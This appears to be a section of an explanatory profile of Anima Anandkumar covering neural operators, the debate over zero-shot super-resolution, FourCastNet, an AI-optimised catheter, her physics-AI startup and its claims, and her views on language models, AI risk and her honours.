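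McGreivy and Hakim emailed every team whose paper they reviewed. Of the 15 responses, seven agreed with them, six disagreed and two added information, and they changed several entries as a result. They didn't publish the arguments, so it is hard to judge the disagreements. When they reran the comparisons in ten papers against stronger solvers, the FNO was one of only three networks that still won. Besides speed, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues stress that neural operators are differentiable, so researchers can directly calculate how a small change in a design would change the result. Most conventional solvers don't allow this.

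### Does a finer grid give finer detail?

Li and colleagues also trained an FNO on a 64 × 64 grid and ran it on a 256 × 256 grid without retraining, which researchers call zero-shot super-resolution. They showed pictures of an example flow, and the prediction looked right. They had stronger numerical evidence that the FNO's error stays steady on finer grids when a new network is trained for each one. On a simpler equation, the error stayed near 1.5% whether they used 256 points or 8,192, while a convolutional network's rose from 10% to 32%.

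In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger claim on three standard problems. They first removed fine detail from all the data, so that only the grid spacing changed between training and testing. The FNO made large errors, adding fine ripples that were in neither the data nor the correct solution. When they kept the grid fixed and changed the amount of detail, the FNO failed again. On the Navier–Stokes problem, the error varied tenfold between resolutions. Training on a mixture of resolutions largely fixed this, even when most of the examples were coarse and needed little computation.

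Subedi and Tewari (2026) proved in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* that zero-shot super-resolution can be impossible even for a very simple linear operator with perfectly known inputs. Intuitively, a wave with 64 peaks has the same value at all 64 points of an evenly spaced grid, so a network that sees only those points can't distinguish it from a flat line. Subedi and Tewari also proved that super-resolution is possible if the true outputs are smooth enough, because such hidden waves then have to be small.

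Anandkumar's group had acknowledged part of this before the critics published. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues wrote that the error at finer scales could not be expected to be near zero, because the training data contain no information about those scales. Their remedy was to require the network's output to satisfy the PDE on the fine grid. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that adding the PDE to training made the results worse, but they seem to have enforced it only at the training resolution, so the two findings may not conflict.

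*Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (Berner, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues, 2025) is the group's fullest account of how to turn common kinds of network into neural operators. The main step is to replace sums over data points with approximate integrals. Suppose three thermometers in one half of a region read 30 degrees and one in the other half reads 20. The plain average is 27.5, and adding thermometers to the hot half would push it higher. Weighting each reading by the area it covers gives 25, however many thermometers each half has. The same kind of weighting works in convolutional networks, graph networks and transformers, the design behind language models.

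With such weights, the network's output settles toward a single answer as the grid gets finer. Berner and colleagues call this discretization convergence, and it is an advantage over ordinary networks. But that answer can still be wrong, and much of the dispute comes from confusing convergence with accuracy. Berner and colleagues also wrote that at least some of the training data must be fine enough to resolve the physics, and that a few finer examples can reduce the error. In practice, this is close to what Sakarvadia and colleagues recommend. The two groups still disagree about whether "zero-shot super-resolution" is a fair name for what these networks do, and on the current evidence the critics have the better case.

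### FourCastNet

*FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) describes the weather model that so excited Huang, built by a team from Nvidia, Caltech, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and several universities. The team trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, so FourCastNet depends on conventional forecasting for its training data. It predicts 20 variables, including wind, temperature and humidity, six hours ahead on a grid of 720 × 1,440 points. It then uses each forecast as the input for the next, reaching a week ahead in 28 steps. A second network predicts rainfall.

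FourCastNet could produce a week's forecast in less than two seconds. Pathak and colleagues put the speedup over conventional forecasting at about 45,000 times, and Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) later put it at 80,000 in *FourCastNet*. For up to three days, the model's accuracy was comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based model, one of the best in the world, and after that it fell slightly behind. The speed comparison wasn't like for like, however, because ECMWF's model tracks more than 150 variables at over 50 heights. The speed is most useful for ensembles, in which forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points to see how uncertain the forecast is. Conventional ensembles had about 50 members, while FourCastNet could produce one with 1,000 members in seconds.

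The first version of FourCastNet probably wasn't a neural operator by the group's later definition. To save memory, it cut the map into small square patches and processed each as a unit. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues wrote that fixed-size patches limit a model to one resolution and don't yield an operator. A later version used an FNO adapted to the sphere.

FourCastNet can fairly be called the first high-resolution global AI weather model. Its grid points are 0.25 degrees apart, or roughly 30 kilometers at the equator, while earlier global AI models used spacings of 2 degrees or more. Some biographies leave out the word "global," but Google's MetNet had already forecast rain in the United States on a one-kilometer grid in 2020, though only hours ahead.

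The claim that it runs at weather agencies needs more qualification. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues reported in 2023 that one agency, ECMWF, was running the spherical version "on an experimental basis" alongside its usual systems. In February 2025 ECMWF put a different AI model, AIFS, into daily operation next to its physics-based one. ECMWF had developed AIFS itself with a different kind of network.

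By 2026 AI forecasting is an established part of the work at a leading center, and FourCastNet is one of several strong models. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes a version designed for ensembles. This version is more accurate than the leading conventional ensembles and about as good as the best AI models based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It is also 8 to 60 times faster than these alternatives. Its weather patterns stay realistic for up to 60 days, though realistic patterns that far ahead are not necessarily correct forecasts.

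### A catheter that bacteria struggle to climb

Bacteria can swim up a urinary catheter against the flow and infect the patient. They travel along the wall, where the liquid moves slowly. In *AI-aided Geometric Design of Anti-infection Catheters* (2023), Zhou, Wan and colleagues tried to stop them with small triangular ridges on the inside of the tube. The ridges throw bacteria off the wall, and the faster, swirling flow near the tips turns them back downstream.

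They described each design with four numbers: a ridge's width, its height, the position of its tip and the distance to the next ridge. They simulated bacteria in channels with various ridges, trained an FNO to predict how far upstream the bacteria would get, and used it to search for the best shape. The search took 15 seconds, after 10 minutes of generating data and 20 minutes of training. They estimated that the same search would take three days with a conventional solver.

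The team saw under a microscope that bacteria collected in the sharp corners of the chosen shape, so they rounded the corners. They 3D-printed tubes with an inner diameter of 1.6 millimeters and connected one end of each to a reservoir of *E. coli*. After an hour, they cut the tubes into pieces and counted the bacteria that grew from each piece. The ridged tubes had about a tenth as many bacteria as smooth ones at the same positions with no flow, and less than a hundredth as many at 8.9 milliliters an hour. An adult typically produces 25 to 60 milliliters of urine an hour, but the team tested slower flows because bacteria climb more easily in them.

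The hundredfold figure compares tubes with ridges to tubes without them, and the AI accounts for only part of that improvement. People had the idea of using ridges, and in simulation the optimized shape was about 20% better than the shapes in the training data. Tingtao Zhou, John Brady and Chiara Daraio conceived the project, while Li and Daniel Huang designed the model and ran the optimization. The paper credits Anandkumar with having "conceptualized and planned the AI framework." The tests used short printed tubes in a laboratory, and it would take a trial in patients to show whether fewer bacteria in the tube means fewer infections.

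## What does she do now, what has she been honored for, and what does she argue?

Anandkumar still holds her chair at Caltech. Since August 2026 she has spoken for Accelerated Understanding, the San Francisco company she founded with her husband, Benedikt Jenik, an AI infrastructure engineer. She also advises the United Nations and the government of Estonia.

The couple started the company in early 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026). That is within about a year of her leaving Nvidia and is consistent with Dastin's report that they were already working on it by late 2024. In slides for the US National AI Advisory Committee, Anandkumar (2024) proposed a "foundation model" for science and engineering, a large model that learns from many kinds of data and that users then adapt to particular jobs. Hers would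 learn from many collections of solved PDEs. The company unveiled a model along these lines on August 25, 2026.

The model uses neural operators instead of a transformer to predict how physical quantities change in space and time. Anandkumar told Dastin that it could replace the separate, brittle mathematical models that businesses now build for each problem. The company plans to sell to businesses before consumers, starting with chip designers, followed by robotics, weather forecasting and energy companies with geological data to analyze. She told Business Standard that the company was already working with chip makers on how to lay out more transistors in less space, where heat is a common problem.

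She declined to discuss funding or to name the chip makers or the computing providers that supplied the hardware. Nvidia didn't answer when Dastin asked whether it was a backer. Young companies are often this secretive, but the secrecy leaves outsiders with little to judge apart from one very large number.

### Five trillion pieces of data

The company says its model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt during tests. According to Dastin, that is about 5 million times what Anthropic's and Google's flagship language models can typically take in, which puts their limit at about a million pieces.

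A physics prompt gets long quickly. A cube of air with 10,000 grid points along each side has 10,000³ = 10¹² points. If each point has a pressure, a temperature and three components of wind velocity, that makes 5 × 10¹² numbers. (The company may have reached its figure another way.) At four bytes each, the numbers fill 20 terabytes, so the work has to be spread over many machines, and getting it to run at all is an engineering achievement.

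It's a poor basis for comparison with a language model, though, because the units are so different. Language models process tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a page. Neighboring points in a physical field are usually almost the same, so measuring a room's temperature every millimeter instead of every centimeter produces a thousand times as many numbers but very little new information.

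The basic transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons, whereas the computation for an FNO's Fourier transform grows only slightly faster than the number of points. But the FNO's Fourier step then discards all but the broadest waves, so a number in the input may not affect the answer. A simple test would be to give the company's model a coarser version of the same prompt. If the prediction barely changed, most of the 5 trillion numbers weren't contributing much.

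Anandkumar wrote in her essay *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026) that the Earth's physical processes span more than twelve orders of magnitude, from micrometers to thousands of kilometers. A grid with 10,000 points a side spans only four of those orders of magnitude. An evenly spaced three-dimensional grid covering all twelve would need 10³⁶ points, so the model will always need good approximations for processes that fall between its points.

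The better measure of quality is the model's error on shapes, materials and conditions it wasn't trained on, checked against trusted simulations or laboratory measurements. Its speed would also need to be compared with that of the best conventional solver at the same accuracy, as McGreivy and Hakim asked of earlier papers. Since the company is selling one model for everything, it would help to know whether that model beats small networks trained for each job. Dastin's article gives none of these figures.

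### The offer from Project Prometheus

In late 2024 Vik Bajaj, an investor and biotech entrepreneur, had dinner with Anandkumar and Jenik in greater Los Angeles. Bajaj later co-founded Prometheus with Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Anandkumar had attended Bezos's small AI summits when she worked at Amazon. Dastin saw records of the meeting and a copy of the offer letter that Bajaj later discussed with the couple, so this part of the story has support beyond their own account.

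The letter proposed that Anandkumar could be the public face of the company, sit on its board and own its scientific vision. Jenik would be a board observer. Together they could get a 35% stake and $1 million a year in salary, rising to $2 million after three months. The letter also outlined more than $2 billion in funding from investors including Bezos.

They turned it down and kept building their own company. Dastin gives no reason. Prometheus, which declined to comment, raised $12 billion in June 2026 and is developing AI to automate the manufacture of complex physical systems. The offer shows how much a well-funded investor thought Anandkumar's name and ideas were worth in 2024. It is weaker evidence about the technology, which Accelerated Understanding had not yet shown publicly.

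### Why she wants physics at the center

"Putting physics at the center is a nature-centric view," Anandkumar told Dastin, contrasting it with a view of intelligence that starts from human language. In her essay, she made a more practical case, writing that science has plenty of ideas but is short of the time and money to test them. An AI that produces more ideas only adds to the number scientists have to sort through.

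Anandkumar argues that speed is only part of what AI offers science. Hindustan Times' *Caltech's Anima Anandkumar says speed just part of AI's story in science* (2026) reported her making that point at the newspaper's leadership summit on November 12. An example shows why the point matters. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 designs a year, and one design in 100 works. It will find about one good design a year whether an AI proposes 1,000 designs or a million. If a simulator can first reject nine in ten of the bad designs and keep all the good ones, 1,000 designs will be reduced to 10 good and 99 bad ones, and the laboratory will find about nine good designs with the same 100 tests. That gain comes entirely from the simulator's accuracy.

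She then argues that data alone can't supply this accuracy. Discoveries lie beyond known examples, where models that learn only from examples tend to be both wrong and overconfident. She mentions a claim that AI had found 2.2 million new material structures, and wrote that many of them did not function as predicted in experiments. Physical laws hold even where nobody has collected data, so developers can penalize a model during training whenever its output breaks a law, and users can check a finished design against it.

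This argument is good where scientists know the equations and can trust them. It is weaker for something like a drug in a human body, where they often don't. Even the catheter, an example she often uses, doesn't quite fit her description. She told Business Standard that her team only had to print and test it at the end, but the team learned only from an experiment that the ridges needed rounded corners.

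Anandkumar is cautious about how well AI predicts extreme weather. She wrote that a few successes with recent hurricanes "do not suffice to make a definitive scientific claim" and that some AI weather models miss "gray swans," storms too rare to appear in their training data. She was less careful about resolution when she compared ordinary networks to a photograph that blurs when you zoom in, and neural operators to vector graphics, which stay sharp. A vector drawing stays sharp because it contains the exact shape, but a neural operator has to estimate the detail between its training points, and Sakarvadia and colleagues found that these estimates can be badly wrong.

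Anandkumar also argues that AI should replace conventional physics solvers altogether. Some others who accept AI in physics keep a conventional solver, run it on a coarse grid to save time, and train a network to correct its errors. But two flows can have the same coarse averages and different small eddies, and they will then develop differently, so no single correction computed from the averages can be right for both. In work she described in the essay, her group trained a neural operator first on coarse simulations and then on a small number of fine ones. They proved that this avoids the problem and gives the best possible statistical estimates of a chaotic system's long-term behavior. Climate scientists need those statistics, but the theorem doesn't cover predictions of what one particular flow will do next, which some engineers need.

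### What about language models?

Anandkumar's criticism of language models ranges from mild to dismissive. In Caltech's *Beyond Buzzwords*, she called them useful in many sciences but said that science also involves modeling, simulation and design. In a TEDx talk in Tallinn, *AI that connects the digital and physical worlds*, she said language models "cannot attack the hard part of science," by which she meant simulating the physics. A 2026 Hindustan Times headline, *Junk LLM obsession and use AI to better understand the world*, is harsher, though "junk" may be the newspaper's word.

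Her own work on language models extends beyond Minecraft. She led the team behind LeanDojo (2023), an open-source framework that connects language models to Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In her essay, she presents this as a complement to neural operators. Lean catches a language model's false steps before they pile up, much as she wants to use the laws of physics to rule out bad designs.

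Anandkumar also wrote in the essay that language models had achieved gold-medal performance in major mathematics contests and changed how many people write software. She added that systems built on them had shown some success in predicting chemical synthesis and finding new uses for drugs. Much of theoretical physics consists of deriving formulas, so a model good at mathematics and programming should be able to do a fair part of it.

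Anandkumar could reply that deriving a formula and simulating a field are different jobs. A physicist can derive, in a single page, the drag on a small ball sinking slowly through honey. But nobody has a formula for how air moves through a particular rack of servers, and the only way to predict that flow is to compute it point by point.

That reply is correct, but a language model doesn't have to compute the flow itself. It can write a program, run a conventional solver and read the result. Anandkumar's own Voyager and Eureka projects relied on language models that wrote code. The simulator has to be fast and accurate enough for the language model to call thousands of times, and a good neural operator would be. Her case for building neural operators therefore seems stronger than her case against language models, and the two kinds of AI may well end up in the same product.

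According to Hindustan Times' *Frontier language models, 'autonomous AI scientist', and more* (2026), Anandkumar told the November summit that consequential breakthroughs would come from scientific discoveries within the next few years, with AI connecting several disciplines. She also encouraged investment in technical research and the humanities.

### The UN board and AI risk

Anandkumar joined the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board in March 2026, according to *Caltech's Anima Anandkumar figures in TIME 100 AI list* (Kumar, 2026). The board advises UN leaders on the benefits and risks of new science and technology. The United Nations' *Board Members* page did not yet list her in May 2026, but the page was probably incomplete, because it listed only nine people and Caltech's *Anima Anandkumar Appointed to UN Scientific Advisory Board* describes a board of 15.

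She told Caltech that she wants the board's work to reach people whom AI now serves badly. Good language models in local languages could help people who don't speak English and have little schooling. AI weather models could help Indian farmers, whose crops depend on the timing of the monsoon. She makes a similar argument about data centers. Speaking to TIME, she raised the fear that they will be used only for surveillance and called that "one possible future," but said that "if democracy is alive," people would also want to use them for weather, climate and scientific discovery. This is more a political hope than a prediction, and it doesn't address the electricity data centers use.

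She told Caltech that there was "a lot of fearmongering" about the dangers of AI, especially in the media, and that some of it was almost science fiction. She wanted a balanced approach grounded in science, and warned against regulation that benefits only big companies or hinders open-source work. Her own group has released FourCastNet openly, so she has a stake in that question and direct experience with open release.

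She didn't say in that interview which fears she considers unfounded. She also didn't discuss, there or in her 2026 essay, whether very capable AI could escape human control or whether people could misuse AI that designs proteins. She writes instead about the risk of unreliability, such as a model producing a confident but wrong storm forecast. It would therefore be a mistake to read her remark about fearmongering as a worked-out position on AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned for years about losing control of AI, sits on the same UN board, and a detailed exchange between them would make her views much clearer.

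### Honors

These are her main honors, with dates from her Caltech CV and, for 2026, from TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026).

| Year | Honor | What it is for | Personal or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Sloan Research Fellowship | Promising early-career researchers | Personal |
| 2022 | ACM Gordon Bell Special Prize | Supercomputing research on COVID-19, in this case GenSLMs | Shared by a large team |
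| 2022, 2023 | NeurIPS Outstanding Paper Awards | Individual papers at the conference | Shared with co-authors |
| 2023 | Guggenheim Fellowship | Scholars and artists with a strong record and further promise | Personal |
| 2023 | Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Senior Fellowship | Research on making AI benefit society | Personal |
| 2025 | IEEE Kiyo Tomiyasu Award | Early- to mid-career work on promising technologies | Personal |
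| 2025 | TIME100 AI Impact Award | Using AI to speed up scientific discovery | Personal |
| 2026 | TIME100 AI | Influence on AI, in her case through fast models of physical processes | Personal |

Her earliest listed prize is a 2009 award from SIGMETRICS, the ACM's group for measuring computer performance, for her thesis on sensor networks. The National Science Foundation and Microsoft gave her early-career awards in 2013, and IIT Madras named her a distinguished alumna in 2024.

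TIME published the 2026 list two days after her company launched. The magazine put her among the "innovators" and described her only as a Caltech professor. Bezos is on the same list, among the "leaders," as co-founder and co-chief executive of Prometheus.

Some of her biographies get her honors slightly wrong. Caltech's *Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar* profile lists the Blavatnik Foundation among the organizations that have given her awards, but her CV lists her as a finalist for its national award in 2024. She became a fellow of the IEEE in 2020, the ACM in 2022 and the AAAI, the main American society for AI research, in 2024, according to her CV. Sources differ by a year on the IEEE and AAAI fellowships, perhaps because societies often announce new fellows the year before their fellowships begin.
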